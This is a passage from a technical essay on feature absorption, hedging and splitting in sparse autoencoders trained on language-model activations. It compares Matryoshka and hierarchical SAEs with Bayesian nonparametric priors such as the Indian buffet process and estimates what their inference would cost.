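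Splitting follows from the same calculation. If four children, each active on 5% of inputs, never overlap and together cover every input where the parent is active, the parent can disappear from the dictionary. This saves all of the 0.722 bits per input used to encode the parent.

A factorised prior is better at preserving features that are independent. Suppose "red" and "triangle" are each active on 10% of inputs, independently, so that encoding both takes 0.938 bits in total. A third feature for "red triangle" could replace both on the 1% of inputs where they coincide. This lowers L0 from 0.20 to 0.19 but raises the total code length to 0.954 bits. No lossless recoding of independent features is shorter than encoding the features themselves, so the prior discourages this kind of composition, while a sparsity penalty rewards it.

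### When feature values vary

The argument for absorption is weaker when feature values vary, because a single absorbed feature cannot reproduce two values that change independently. Suppose that on inputs with the child, the parent and child values are independent, each with mean 1 and variance s². The combined direction (p + q)/√2 can match their sum but not their difference, so the average squared error is s².

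Let the values and the noise be Gaussian, let the noise have variance σ² in every coordinate, and write r for s²/σ². The worse fit then costs

(r − ln(1 + r)) / (2 ln 2)

bits for each input with the child. The logarithm appears because the absorbed code has one value fewer to specify, which recovers part of the cost. Absorption saves 0.112 bits per input, or 2.24 bits for each input with the child. The two are equal when r is about 4.9. The true features are therefore more probable if the standard deviation of the values is more than about 2.2 times that of the noise.

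A rough estimate suggests this could often happen. The ordinary BatchTopK SAE of Bussmann and colleagues explains 72% of the variance in Gemma-2-2B's activations at an L0 of 40. If the 40 active features share that variance equally, and the other 28% is noise spread evenly over the 2,304 dimensions, a typical feature value is about 12 times the standard deviation of the noise. In the 20% and 5% example, the true features then score higher if their values vary independently by more than about 18% of their typical size. For a rarer pair, with the parent active on 1% of inputs and the child on 0.1%, the threshold is about 28%.

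Variation of this size seems plausible, but it discourages absorption only to the extent that the parent's and child's values vary independently. If they rise and fall together, the absorbed feature can represent both.

In a BatchTopK SAE, by contrast, silencing the parent lets another feature fire elsewhere in the batch, so absorption reduces total error if that feature removes more error than the s² that absorption adds. A Bayesian model with varying values could therefore absorb less than an SAE, even though its prior on the on–off pattern favours absorption.

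Varying values can also produce a halfway state. When Chanin and colleagues gave the parent's value a variance of 0.1 in their artificial data, the SAE showed *partial absorption*:

| True parent | True child | SAE's parent feature | SAE's child feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

Judging by the numbers, the child's feature supplies about 0.78 of the parent's direction, and the parent's feature adds the rest. At a true value of 0.75, there is nothing left to add, so the parent's feature is inactive. In the second row, the SAE's values sum to 1.49 instead of 2, so this arrangement still has a lower L1 penalty. The 2024 absorption rate would exclude that row because the parent's feature is active, but the *SAEBench* score would be 0.78.

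The IBP assigns the same probability to an on–off pattern whether an active feature's value is 0.22 or 1, so partial absorption does not make the pattern more probable. A model that combines the IBP with an exponential prior on the values would still favor partial absorption to some extent, because the exponential prior acts like an L1 penalty.

Nobody appears to have tested any of this by publishing an absorption score for a Bayesian model. The closest candidate for such a test is BeFOND, proposed by Vafaii and colleagues, which has a factorised on–off prior and a linear-Gaussian decoder but a fixed number of features. Because its features are purely on or off, the true and absorbed dictionaries produce exactly the same sums, and the parent lacks the protection that varying feature values could provide. The derivation therefore predicts absorption most clearly for this kind of model.

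The main evaluation of BeFOND on Gemma-2-2B covers concept detection and targeted interventions, but not absorption. On synthetic data with correlated features, BeFOND recovered the true directions better than BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. This is some evidence against severe absorption, since an absorbed child points in the wrong direction. But the measure averages over all features, so it could be high even if a minority of families show absorption. Baker, Li and colleagues describe another probabilistic SAE, but it has Gaussian feature values instead of on–off variables, so the calculation for an on–off prior does not apply to it.

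### Why a nested loss resists absorption

In the "Lily" example, turning off the parent raised the first prefix's error from 1 to 2. If the child is active on 5% of inputs, absorption raises that prefix's average error by 0.05.

The size of the penalty depends on how far apart the two features are in the order. Let the parent be in position i and the child in a later position j. With W_i as the total weight of the prefixes that contain feature i, the prefixes that contain the parent but not the child have weight W_i − W_j. If the directions are perpendicular and the parent's value is v, silencing the parent adds

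(W_i − W_j)v²

to the nested loss on every input with the child. In the five-group Matryoshka SAE, W_i − W_j is 4 if the parent is in the first group and the child in the last, and 1 if they are in neighbouring groups.

The benefit and the penalty of absorption both arise only on inputs that contain the child feature, so the child's frequency does not affect which is larger. A nested loss can therefore protect a parent from rare children as well as common ones.

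With an L1 penalty, the protection against absorption is incomplete. Under partial absorption of degree δ, the error of a prefix without the child rises by δ², while the L1 penalty falls roughly in proportion to δ when δ is small, so a little absorption still lowers the total loss. BatchTopK doesn't favor partial absorption in this way, because a parent that fires weakly still uses up an activation.

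Bussmann and colleagues tested nested training on artificial data with a tree of features, in which each child could appear only if its parent did. They trained an ordinary SAE and a Matryoshka SAE, each with 20 features and an L1 penalty. In the ordinary SAE, parents stopped firing when their children fired, and the directions of parents and children became similar. In the Matryoshka SAE, parents stayed active and nearly all the directions matched the true ones, with slight mixing.

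The same contrast appeared in the transformer trained on children's stories. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 features had separate features for "Lily" and "Sue", but its general feature for female words still fired on both names.

The largest test used the first-letter task on Gemma-2-2B. At an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. The Matryoshka SAE also had less splitting, needing an average of one feature per letter compared with three for the BatchTopK. Both SAEs used the same training data in the same order, so the nested loss is the most likely cause of the difference.

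### Where the protection ends

If parent and child are in the same group, W_i − W_j is zero and the nested loss does nothing to prevent absorption. This could affect many features, since more than half of the dictionary in the Gemma-2-2B experiment is in the last group. The first-letter test would probably miss most of these cases because many first letters are common enough for their features to appear early. A low score is therefore weak evidence about rare parents with even rarer children. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* also cautions that features within a prefix can remain redundant or composed, though it does not report absorption within a group.

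Smaller groups would separate more families, but the protection also requires the parent to come before the child, which a nested loss does not ensure. When the child comes first, the nested loss favors absorption. In the earlier example where a child with three times its parent's value came first, a first feature with direction q leaves an error of 1 on an input with both features. A first feature with direction p + 3q leaves no error on that input, but it would absorb the parent completely. The best first direction in that example is about 3 degrees from p + 3q.

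Hedging, the mixing of correlated features when there are too few to go round, is the other limit. It differs from absorption in several ways:

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Sparsity constraint | Reconstruction error |
| Does the child have its own feature? | Yes | No |
| Gets worse in | Wider SAEs | Narrower SAEs |
| Effect on the parent's encoder | Subtracts some of the child | Adds some of the child |
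| Effect on the parent's direction | None | Adds some of the child |
| Relation required | Parent and child | Any correlation |

The last row means that hedging could affect far more features than absorption. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with a single feature on data with two true features, the first active on 25% of inputs. When the second was active on 20% of the inputs where the first was active and 10% of the rest, the SAE mixed some of the second into its feature. A strong enough L1 penalty prevented this. When the second was instead more likely to be active without the first, the SAE's feature included a negative amount of it, and a stronger penalty did not help. An SAE with two features recovered both true features in each case.

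They also looked for hedging in an SAE with 8,192 features on Gemma-2-2B. When they added one feature and continued training, the new feature came to respond to style sheets in web pages. The existing feature that lost most of the new direction responds to "rel", an attribute that web pages use to link to style sheets and other files. The "rel" feature had apparently contained part of the more specific concept before that concept had its own feature.

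The first-letter test does not detect this kind of mixing, because it checks whether the parent fails to fire on inputs where it should, and a hedged parent fires more strongly on those inputs. The absorption rate of 0.05 therefore does not show that the parent's direction is free of its children's content.

Prefix weights cannot always balance the two effects when the children differ in frequency. In one artificial example, three children appeared on 2%, 20% and 50% of the inputs with their parent. The best weight for the inner prefix was about 0.17. Even at that weight, the parent's feature contained a little of the most common child, while one of the rarer children had absorbed a little of the parent.

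A Bayesian model with an open-ended list of features is less likely to hedge, because it can add a separate feature for the child. In the earlier hedging example, where the parent appears alone on 30% of inputs and with its child on 10%, a single on–off feature leaves an average error of 0.075. Under a factorised prior, encoding a second feature for the child takes 0.47 bits per input, and the better fit saves more than this if the noise variance is below about 0.115. The prior would then favour absorption between the two features. In practice, computation also needs a *truncation level*, a finite limit on the number of features. If that limit is too low, the reconstruction error will favour hedging here as well.

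## Can a prior say that one feature implies another?

A factorised prior encourages absorption because it treats parent and child features as independent. Statisticians have built several priors that drop this independence, but only some relate features to each other, while others relate inputs or feature directions. Nobody appears to have fitted any of them to language-model activations, so their effect on absorption can only be calculated, not observed. The only experiments on language models use SAEs with a built-in hierarchy.

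### Three dictionaries with the same cost

In the running example, a parent is active on 20% of inputs and its child on 5%, always together with the parent. A prior with an implication rule draws the parent first, with probability 0.2. It then draws the child with probability 0.25 if the parent is on, and leaves it off otherwise. The average cost in bits per input is

H(0.2) + 0.2 × H(0.25) = 0.722 + 0.162 = 0.884

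A factorised prior needs 1.008 bits for the true features and 0.896 for the absorbed ones, so it favours the absorbed features. The implication rule favours the true features instead.

The absorbed features have a regularity of their own, though, because they are never on together. A prior that can encode exclusion draws the child first, with probability 0.05, and draws the parent only if the child is off, with probability 0.15/0.95, or about 0.158:

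H(0.05) + 0.95 × H(0.158) = 0.286 + 0.598 = 0.884

The shortest possible average description length is exactly the same for both dictionaries. An input has neither feature, the parent alone, or both, with probabilities 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. Each dictionary gives each case its own on–off pattern, so the minimum length depends only on these probabilities. A prior on the patterns can therefore favour the true features only if it allows one feature to imply another but not to exclude it.

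Even then the margin is only 0.012 bits per input. It falls to about 0.000013 bits for a parent active on 1% of inputs and a child active on 0.1%. A factorised prior favours absorption of that rarer pair by 0.0067 bits, about 500 times as much. The implication rule therefore removes the reward for absorption but adds almost no penalty.

It also leaves a third dictionary in the running. Let p and q again be the perpendicular directions of "female name" and "Lily":

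| Dictionary | Directions | Active for "Mary" | Active for "Lily" | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | p, q | p | p and q | 0.25 |
| Absorbed | p, p + q | p | p + q | 0.20 |
| Inverted | p + q, −q | p + q and −q | p + q | 0.35 |

In the inverted dictionary, the second feature means "not Lily" and is active only when the first one is. Encoding both features takes H(0.2) + 0.2 × H(0.75) bits, which is again 0.884. A feature like "not Lily" is plausible, since three of the features Griffiths and Ghahramani found in their photographs were active when an object was absent.

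With purely on–off features, all three dictionaries reproduce every activation exactly, so no amount of data can show which one is right. The choice depends on our other assumptions. A preference for low L0 selects the absorbed dictionary. A Gaussian prior on the directions selects the true one because it favors shorter directions. This preference applies only once, but it decides the choice when the on–off penalties are equal. It has no effect if every direction must have length one, as in most SAEs. The data can help only when the values of parent and child vary independently.

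### Priors that relate features to each other

*Correlated Non-Parametric Latent Feature Models* (Doshi-Velez and Ghahramani, 2009) adds a layer of categories above the features. One random matrix assigns inputs to categories, a second assigns features to categories, and an input gets its features through its categories. For example, an image of a desk is likely to contain a pen.

In the simplest version, the DP-IBP, a Dirichlet process puts each input in exactly one category and an IBP chooses the features of each category. If one category contains only the parent and another contains both parent and child, the child never appears alone, so the model can express "child only if parent" exactly. But it can express exclusion just as easily, with one category for each absorbed feature, so it gives no lasting advantage to the true features.

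The IBP-IBP lets an input belong to several categories, and a feature is on if any of them contains it. A child feature still implies its parent when every category containing the child also contains the parent. But the prior can't make two features mutually exclusive, because categories switch on independently and an extra category never turns a feature off, so features from different categories will sometimes occur together. Allowing implication but not exclusion favours the true features over the absorbed ones. Doshi-Velez and Ghahramani leave negative correlations to future work, but the lack of negative correlations in the IBP-IBP is an advantage for preventing absorption.

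In a third version, called "noisy-or", each active category that contains a feature fails to turn it on with some probability. If that probability is 0.1 and the only active category contains both parent and child, the child appears without its parent 9% of the time. This version can express only a correlation between parent and child, unless the failure probability is zero.

Doshi-Velez and Ghahramani compared the models on five datasets with 155 to 750 inputs each, including joke ratings, gene expression and objects in a robot's camera images. The DP-IBP predicted held-out values better than the basic IBP on four of the five, and the IBP-IBP did so on three. They attribute much of the gap between simpler and more complex models to the difficulty of inference, so the version with the more suitable assumptions is also harder to fit.

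*Beta diffusion trees and hierarchical feature allocations* (Heaukulani, Knowles and Ghahramani, 2014) introduces another prior that allows implication but not exclusion, the *beta diffusion tree*. Each input starts at the root of a random tree and travels along its branches. At a branching point, a copy of the input may go down a side branch while the original continues. At a stopping point, a copy may go no further. The ends of the branches are the features, and an input has every feature that at least one of its copies reaches.

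If no copies stop, every input that takes a side branch also reaches the end of the branch it left. Suppose a fifth of the inputs take one side branch, and a quarter of those take a further branch from it. The ends of these two branches are then the parent and child features, and encoding which of them an input has takes 0.884 bits on average. If copies can stop, some inputs may have the child without the parent, so the implication weakens to a correlation. The tree cannot express exclusion, because whether an input is copied at one point does not affect whether it stops at another. Heaukulani and colleagues tested the model by predicting missing values in gene-expression and development data.

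The *cascading Indian buffet process* links features through several layers. In *Learning the Structure of Deep Sparse Graphical Models* (Adams, Wallach and Ghahramani, 2010), the first buffet's customers are the coordinates of the data, such as pixels, and its dishes are hidden units that influence them. Each dish then becomes a customer in the next buffet, where it chooses the units that influence it. The number of layers is always finite, because K customers choose only about α ln K different dishes when K is large. With α = 3, a layer of more than eight units tends to have a smaller layer above it.

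The buffets here determine which units are connected. To compute a unit's activity, the model adds the weighted values of the connected units above it, a bias and Gaussian noise, then squashes the total to a number between −1 and 1. A negative bias and a large positive weight make a child rare without its parent, but the noise means it can still occur. A negative weight makes a child rare when its parent is on. The model can thus approximate both implication and exclusion, so it does not clearly favor the true features. In experiments on three sets of images, Adams and colleagues typically found three hidden layers, which had 260, 120 and 35 units for video frames of a single face.

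### A tree of inputs

The *phylogenetic Indian buffet process* also contains a tree, but it relates inputs instead of features. Miller, Griffiths and Jordan (2012), in *The Phylogenetic Indian Buffet Process*, place the inputs at the ends of a known tree, all at distance 1 from the root. Each feature has a probability π and starts at the root switched off. Along a stretch of length t, it switches on with probability

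1 − (1 − π)^t

and then stays on for every input below that point. Closely related inputs therefore tend to share features. If π is 0.05 and two inputs share the first half of their paths, an input has the feature with probability 0.52 when the other one does.

This could suit text, where neighbouring words from one document share features and the basic IBP would treat that sharing as coincidence. But Miller and colleagues generate each feature independently of the others, so their prior cannot express "child only if parent", or even a correlation between features. Chen, Gao and Zhao (2013), in *Posterior Contraction Rates of the Phylogenetic Indian Buffet Processes*, later proved how quickly the posteriors of this model and the ordinary IBP concentrate around the truth as data accumulate. They also applied the phylogenetic model to cancer genomics, where the inputs are not exchangeable.

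### One position on a tree

Two other well-known priors arrange their components in a hierarchy but don't give each input a free choice of features. *Tree-Structured Stick Breaking Processes for Hierarchical Data* (Adams, Ghahramani and Jordan, 2010) sends each input down a tree of unlimited width and depth. At each node, one random fraction sets the probability that the input stops there, and a second set of fractions sets the probability of moving to each child if it continues. The input takes its parameters from the single node where it stops. In one version, each node's parameters are a noisy copy of its parent's.

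For "Lily", this amounts to absorption by design. The input stops at the "Lily" node and does not separately use the "female name" node above it, so the "Lily" node has to contain the whole of p + q. Unlike an SAE with absorption, the tree still records that "Lily" is a special case of "female name".

The *nested Chinese restaurant process* gives each input a path down a tree of restaurants. *The nested Chinese restaurant process and Bayesian nonparametric inference of topic hierarchies* (Blei, Griffiths and Jordan, 2007) applies it to collections of documents. For each document, the process starts at the root restaurant and chooses a table at random, with popular tables more likely. Each table leads to a restaurant on the next level, where the process chooses again. Each restaurant has a topic, which is a probability distribution over words. The model then draws proportions for the levels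 of the document's path and uses them to choose which level's topic generates each word.

A document can reach a child only through its parent, so the paths satisfy "child only if parent" exactly. The parent's content also stays in the parent topic instead of moving into its children. Every document passes through the root, and the proportions favour early levels, so the root topic fits the data best when it contains words that all documents use. In 536 abstracts from a computer science journal, Blei and colleagues found 25 topics, with words such as "the" and "of" at the root and areas of computer science below it.

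The restriction to one path is a serious problem for activations, because a document cannot be both "French" and "legal writing" unless one lies below the other. With ten colours and ten shapes, a tree would need ten colour nodes and ten shape nodes under each, 110 nodes in total, where a dictionary needs 20 features. Blei and colleagues mention a variant in which a document follows several paths, which would come closer to a set of features.

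### Priors on the directions

A prior can also relate the directions of features without relating their activity. *The Infinite Hierarchical Factor Regression Model* (Rai and Daumé, 2009) does this for gene expression, where each feature represents a biological pathway. The model uses an IBP to choose which genes each pathway affects. Pairs of pathways then merge at random, going backwards in imaginary time, until one common ancestor remains. The directions drift away from that ancestor in Gaussian steps, so pathways that separated recently have similar directions. Every sample has a value for every pathway, so the model has no on–off pattern in which a child could depend on a parent.

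A prior that represents hierarchy by giving related features similar directions can favour absorption. Suppose a child's direction equals its parent's direction, p, plus a Gaussian step with a typical length of one. The absorbed direction p + q is one unit away from p, while the true direction q is √2 away. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, the prior then favours p + q by about 1,660 bits. A prior centred on zero favours q by the same amount, so the choice of centre can determine which dictionary is selected.

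Near-duplicate directions are a different problem. Bhattacharya and Bhattacharya (2026), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Factor Analysis via Marginalized Dirichlet Process Column Clustering*, point out that the beta process, which underlies the IBP, has no way to mark two features as redundant. Their model generates a fixed number of candidate directions one by one. Candidate i is a new direction with probability α/(α + i − 1), and otherwise an exact copy of an earlier one. Identical candidates count as a single feature. Each coordinate of a new direction can also be exactly zero, so the model can delete a feature.

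In two simulations with known answers, they compared this method with the multiplicative gamma process and the cumulative shrinkage process, the two priors that shrink later features:

| True number of features | Column clustering | Multiplicative gamma | Cumulative shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 13 | 4 |
| 10 | 10 | 22 | 10 |

Column clustering also had the smallest errors in both simulations. The comparison did not include the IBP, whose on–off prior indirectly discourages duplicates. If a feature active on 20% of inputs is split into two identical features, each active on half of those inputs, a factorised prior needs 0.938 bits per input instead of 0.722. Duplicates can still persist during computation. Doshi-Velez and Ghahramani often found repeated features in their noisy-or model, and warn that the time they take to disappear can grow exponentially with the size of the dataset.

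Clustering would do little about absorption. The directions p and p + q are 45 degrees apart, so they are not near-duplicates, and merging them would lose the distinction between "female name" and "Lily".

### Building the hierarchy into an SAE

Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, impose implication through the structure of the network. Their hierarchical SAE has a top level of general features, each with a small SAE of its own for its children. With the letters simplified, the reconstruction is

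x̂ = Σ_j (f_j d_j + U_j s_j(V_j x))

The sum runs over the 32 top-level features with the largest values. Feature j contributes its direction d_j times its value f_j. The matrix V_j reduces the input to four or eight numbers, the small SAE s_j activates one of 16 or 64 children, and U_j maps the result back to the full space. Each small SAE runs only when its top-level feature is active, so a child is never active without its parent.

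The design follows earlier work by Park and colleagues, who found that language models represent a specific concept as the general one plus a difference. For example, "corgi" is "dog" plus whatever distinguishes a corgi from other dogs. In the notation of the "Lily" example, the child's direction should be q, not p + q.

The architecture also changes the incentive to absorb. Children do not count towards the limit of 32, so "Lily" takes up one place whether the SAE uses parent and child or a single absorbed feature. Absorption within a family is impossible, but a separate top-level feature could still take the direction p + q and stop "female name" from activating. Each parent keeps only one child, which builds in exclusion, but only between siblings. This suits dog breeds better than children that can occur together. Because the small SAE always picks a child, that child's value has to be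 near zero for an input such as "Mary" that needs only the parent. Muchane and colleagues found weak values where no child was relevant.

The loss is the error of the full reconstruction plus 0.1 times the error of the top level alone, plus two small penalties. It is therefore a nested loss with two groups.

Muchane and colleagues trained their hierarchical SAE on a billion activation vectors from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, using Wikipedia articles in many languages. One top-level feature responded to marriage, with children for "divorce", "engagement" and "marriage". The hierarchical SAE reconstructed the activations better than TopK SAEs with as many features as its top level. It also had less absorption on the first-letter test, and its absorption rose more slowly with dictionary size. Part of the gain in reconstruction must come from the extra children, which also allow up to twice as many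 active features per input. The comparison did not include a Matryoshka SAE, so it is unclear how much the strict hierarchy adds to a nested loss.

They also translated 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German and compared the eight strongest features on the last token in each language. Between English and French, an average of 8.4 features out of 16 appeared in only one of the two languages, against 9.8 for the ordinary SAE. The ordinary SAE had the higher average for all six pairs of languages, which suggests that the top-level features are somewhat more general.

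However, *Tree SAE* (Cao et al., 2026) reports that a rule based on activity alone, "the child is active only when the parent is", often pairs unrelated concepts. Some of these pairs arise by chance. If one feature is active on 90% of inputs, an unrelated feature with only five activations has a 59% chance of being active only when the first one is.

A Bayesian prior would reject most such coincidences. Naming one parent among 65,536 features takes 16 bits, and if that parent is active on 90% of inputs, five activations of the child save less than one bit. If the parent is active on 20% of inputs, a rare child saves about 2.3 bits per activation, so seven activations are enough to justify the link. But enough data would also justify links that are real but uninformative, such as a feature for an English name that fires only when a feature for English text does. Cao and colleagues add a second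 condition, based on how parent and child contribute to the reconstruction. They report that the resulting SAE learns far more genuine parent–child pairs than existing ones and remains competitive on several standard benchmarks.

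## What does inference cost?

An SAE computes a code in one pass through its encoder. A model with an IBP prior has no encoder, so an algorithm has to search for probable codes for each input while it learns the dictionary. Statisticians have published timings for several such algorithms, mostly on 10,000 inputs or fewer. The computational requirements at the size of an SAE are calculated from the algorithms' formulas rather than measured.

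### Too many codes

The wet lawn example had only four possible codes. With K features there are 2^K, which is about 10^19,728 for 65,536 features. Even if we knew that exactly 40 features were active, about 10^145 codes would remain. The inputs also depend on one another, because together they determine the dictionary. Doshi-Velez, Miller and colleagues (2009) point out in *Variational Inference for the Indian Buffet Process* that the full posterior for N inputs therefore covers 2^(NK) binary matrices.

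If the dictionary is known and its directions are perpendicular, the squared error splits into one term per feature. An algorithm can then decide each feature separately, so the number of codes does not matter. When directions overlap, the error also contains a term for every overlapping pair, so whether one feature should be on depends on which others are on. Overlap is unavoidable with 65,536 features in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B.

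### Gibbs sampling

Griffiths and Ghahramani used *Gibbs sampling*, which starts from a guess and redraws one unknown at a time while holding the rest fixed. Over a long run, it visits each state in proportion to its posterior probability. For the linear-Gaussian model, the *uncollapsed* version repeats three steps:

1. Go through every entry of Z and switch it on or off at random, with the probability implied by everything else.
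2. For each input, propose a Poisson(α/N) number of new features, with directions drawn from the prior.
3. Redraw the dictionary from its Gaussian posterior given the codes.

In the first step, suppose m of the other inputs have the feature and switching it on lowers the squared error by Δ. The odds that it comes on are

(m/(N − m)) × exp(Δ/(2σ²))

where σ² is the noise variance. For a feature active on 1% of inputs and an improvement of 10σ², the odds are 148/99, so the feature comes on with probability 0.60.

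The *collapsed* version averages over all possible dictionaries instead of drawing one, which can be done with a formula in the linear-Gaussian model. The codes can then usually change more freely, but every decision involves the whole dataset, because all the information about the directions comes from the other inputs.

Doshi-Velez and Ghahramani (2009), in *Accelerated Sampling for the Indian Buffet Process*, found a way to keep the advantage for less computation. Their sampler stores the mean and covariance of the dictionary's posterior. For each input, it removes that input's contribution, redraws the code using the remaining posterior, and adds the contribution back. They compared this with the collapsed sampler and with a partly collapsed one, which draws directions for existing features but averages over them for new ones. These are the times in seconds for one sweep through the data:

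| Data | Inputs | Dimensions | Collapsed | Partly collapsed | Accelerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces in varied lighting | 722 | 1,032 | 8,759 | 18 | 26 |
| Faces with accessories | 2,600 | 1,598 | Too slow | 13,292 | 121 |
| Brain recordings | 4,400 | 32 | 112,692 | 13 | 22 |
| Piano music | 10,000 | 161 | Too slow | Too slow | 222 |

One sweep of the collapsed sampler over the brain recordings took 31 hours. The accelerated sampler was the only one that worked on all the datasets, though it was not always the fastest.

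### One sweep at the size of an SAE

Take 500 million inputs (N), 65,536 features (K) and 2,304 dimensions (D). Ignoring constant factors, one sweep takes this many multiply-adds:

| Method | Formula | Multiply-adds |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed Gibbs | N³(K² + KD) | 5.6 × 10³⁵ |
| Uncollapsed Gibbs, as published | NK²D | 4.9 × 10²¹ |
| Accelerated Gibbs | N(K² + KD) | 2.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| Uncollapsed Gibbs with a running error | NKD | 7.5 × 10¹⁶ |
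| SAE encoder, one pass | NKD | 7.5 × 10¹⁶ |

The published uncollapsed formula assumes that the sampler recomputes the whole reconstruction for every decision. If the sampler instead keeps the current error vector x − x̂ and updates it whenever a feature switches on or off, each decision needs only one dot product of length D. Redrawing the dictionary adds little arithmetic if the program skips the zeros in the codes. A sweep then takes about as much arithmetic as one pass of an SAE's encoder.

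The accelerated sampler loses its advantage at this size. Most of its test datasets had more dimensions than features (the faces with accessories had 15 to 80 features), but a large SAE has far more features than dimensions, so the sampler's K² term becomes the larger one. The covariance matrix alone has 4.3 billion entries.

The uncollapsed sampler's disadvantage is that it needs many sweeps. Training an SAE takes about five products of size KD per input, two to compute the reconstruction and three to compute the gradients. One pass over the inputs takes about 3.8 × 10¹⁷ multiply-adds, as many as five Gibbs sweeps. Doshi-Velez and Ghahramani ran their samplers for up to 500 sweeps on real data, and that many sweeps here would take a hundred times as much arithmetic as training the SAE. On artificial data, all three samplers needed about 50 sweeps to produce the equivalent of one independent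 sample.

An encoder computes all 65,536 sums for an input at once, while a Gibbs sampler must make 65,536 draws one after another, because each depends on the earlier ones. Suppose a machine needs ten microseconds per draw and handles 2,048 inputs in parallel. One sweep through 500 million inputs then takes 44 hours, and 500 sweeps take two and a half years.

Splitting inference across more machines would speed it up. *Parallel Markov Chain Monte Carlo for the Indian Buffet Process* introduces a sampler that divides the work between processors and still converges to the exact posterior, whereas earlier attempts added approximations. A program could also use one matrix product to find the few features with a realistic chance of switching on, then consider only those. But that matrix product is most of the computation in an SAE's encoder.

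### Why samplers get stuck

More sweeps may not be enough, because a sampler can *mix* slowly, meaning that it takes many steps to move between different explanations of the data. Doshi-Velez's 2009 thesis on the IBP gives two reasons why the uncollapsed sampler mixes slowly. It proposes new features from the prior, which rarely fit the data, and it changes codes and directions in separate steps.

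Both problems should be severe for language-model activations. In 2,304 dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random direction and a missing feature's direction has a standard deviation of 1/48, or about 0.02. Even a similarity of 0.5 is 24 standard deviations above the mean, so blind proposals would practically never find the feature. The partly collapsed sampler avoids this by averaging over the new direction.

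Absorption is an example of the second problem. Suppose the sampler has reached the absorbed dictionary, in which "Lily" uses a single feature with direction p + q, and the noise variance is 0.05. Switching on the parent for one "Lily" input changes the reconstruction to 2p + q and raises the squared error by about 1. If the parent is active on 15% of inputs, this happens with probability

(0.15/0.85) × e⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.000008

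The sampler can reach the true dictionary only if the parent turns on for most "Lily" inputs and the child's direction changes to q. Neither change is likely without the other, so the sampler stays where it is, even if varying feature values make the true dictionary more probable. Absorption in a fitted model may therefore depend on where the sampler started as well as on the prior.

An SAE does not face this barrier, because its feature values are continuous. The proof about partial absorption showed that the reconstruction stays exact along a path from the true dictionary to the absorbed one. Gradient descent can follow this path in either direction, and a nested loss decreases towards the true features when parent and child are in the right groups.

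Samplers can also propose larger moves, such as merging two features or splitting one, and accept or reject the whole change. But the thesis reports that simple versions of these moves are rarely accepted when the number of dimensions is large.

*Label switching* also complicates inference. Reordering the features leaves the posterior unchanged, so every dictionary of K features appears in K! equivalent versions. If half of the samples list p first and half list q first, the average direction in both positions is (p + q)/2, which is neither feature. A researcher has to match features between samples before averaging, as Paulo and Belrose had to match features between SAEs.

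Sorting features by probability, as in the stick-breaking construction, helps identify them only when their frequencies clearly differ. Suppose two features are active on 5,000 and 5,050 inputs. Even with the codes known exactly, the posterior probability that the rarer feature ranks first is about 31%. In the long tail of a large dictionary, thousands of features would have neighbours this close, so a position in the sorted list would not identify a feature.

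### Choosing where to stop

A computer cannot store infinitely many features. Teh and colleagues handled this with *slice sampling*, which uses the stick-breaking order to decide how many features to consider. In each round, the sampler draws a random threshold between zero and the probability of the rarest feature in use. It then breaks the stick further until the next feature's probability falls below the threshold, and draws directions for the added features from the prior. Only features with probabilities above the threshold can switch on in that round. At the end of the round, it redraws the probabilities and discards unused features.

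Because the threshold changes every round, no feature is permanently excluded, and the method remains exact in the long run. The method also works when no formula exists for averaging over the dictionary. Gupta, Phung and Venkatesh (2012), in *A Slice Sampler for Restricted Hierarchical Beta Process*, chose it for this reason and because they consider any truncation level set in advance arbitrary. Zhang (2022), in *Sparse Infinite Random Feature Latent Variable Modeling*, used it for a model with a non-linear decoder. But each sweep requires the same one-by-one decisions as uncollapsed Gibbs sampling, and new directions again come from the prior.

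*Variational inference* replaces sampling with optimisation. Doshi-Velez and colleagues approximate the posterior with a simpler distribution, in which each entry of Z is on or off independently, with its own probability. Their algorithm takes turns updating these probabilities, the distributions of the directions and those of the stick fractions. Each update moves the approximation closer to the posterior, and the algorithm stops when the improvement becomes negligible.

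This requires a truncation level K, and they prove how much it can matter. A quarter of the total absolute difference between the data distributions of the truncated and infinite models is at most

1 − exp(−Nα(α/(1 + α))^K)

For 30 inputs and α = 5, the bound is 0.016 at K = 50. For 500 million inputs and α = 40, it falls to 0.01 at about K = 1,147. The bound applies to data generated by the basic IBP, which would have only about 824 features on average in a dataset of that size, so it doesn't show that an SAE with 65,536 features is far larger than necessary. If real activations need 60,000 features, truncating at 1,147 removes most of them.

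On 721 photographs of faces, the variational method fitted held-out data much better than an uncollapsed Gibbs sampler, which quickly got stuck. The variational method can improve on a bad start because it begins with uncertain codes. With five features it took 177 seconds and the sampler took 464, but with 25 features it took 19,061 seconds and the sampler took 2,974. On speech recordings with only ten dimensions, it was both slower and less accurate. Activations have thousands of dimensions, which favours the variational method. It can still end in a poor local optimum, so Doshi-Velez and colleagues restarted each run several times, which adds computing time.

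The independence assumption also prevents the approximation from representing explaining away, one of the benefits of the Bayesian model. In the wet-lawn example, rain had posterior probability 0.884 and the sprinkler 0.065. If they were independent, the probability of both would be 0.057, but the exact posterior gives 0.013.

Storage is another obstacle, since 500 million inputs with 65,536 probabilities each would fill about 130 terabytes. *Stochastic* variational inference avoids this by processing the inputs in small batches and storing only the parameters that describe the dictionary. *An Empirical Study of Stochastic Variational Algorithms for the Beta Bernoulli Process* (Shah, Knowles and Ghahramani, 2015) compared several versions on artificial, image and genetic data. The best ones preserved the dependence between features of the same input, which is the part of inference that takes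 the most computation.

### Settling for one good code

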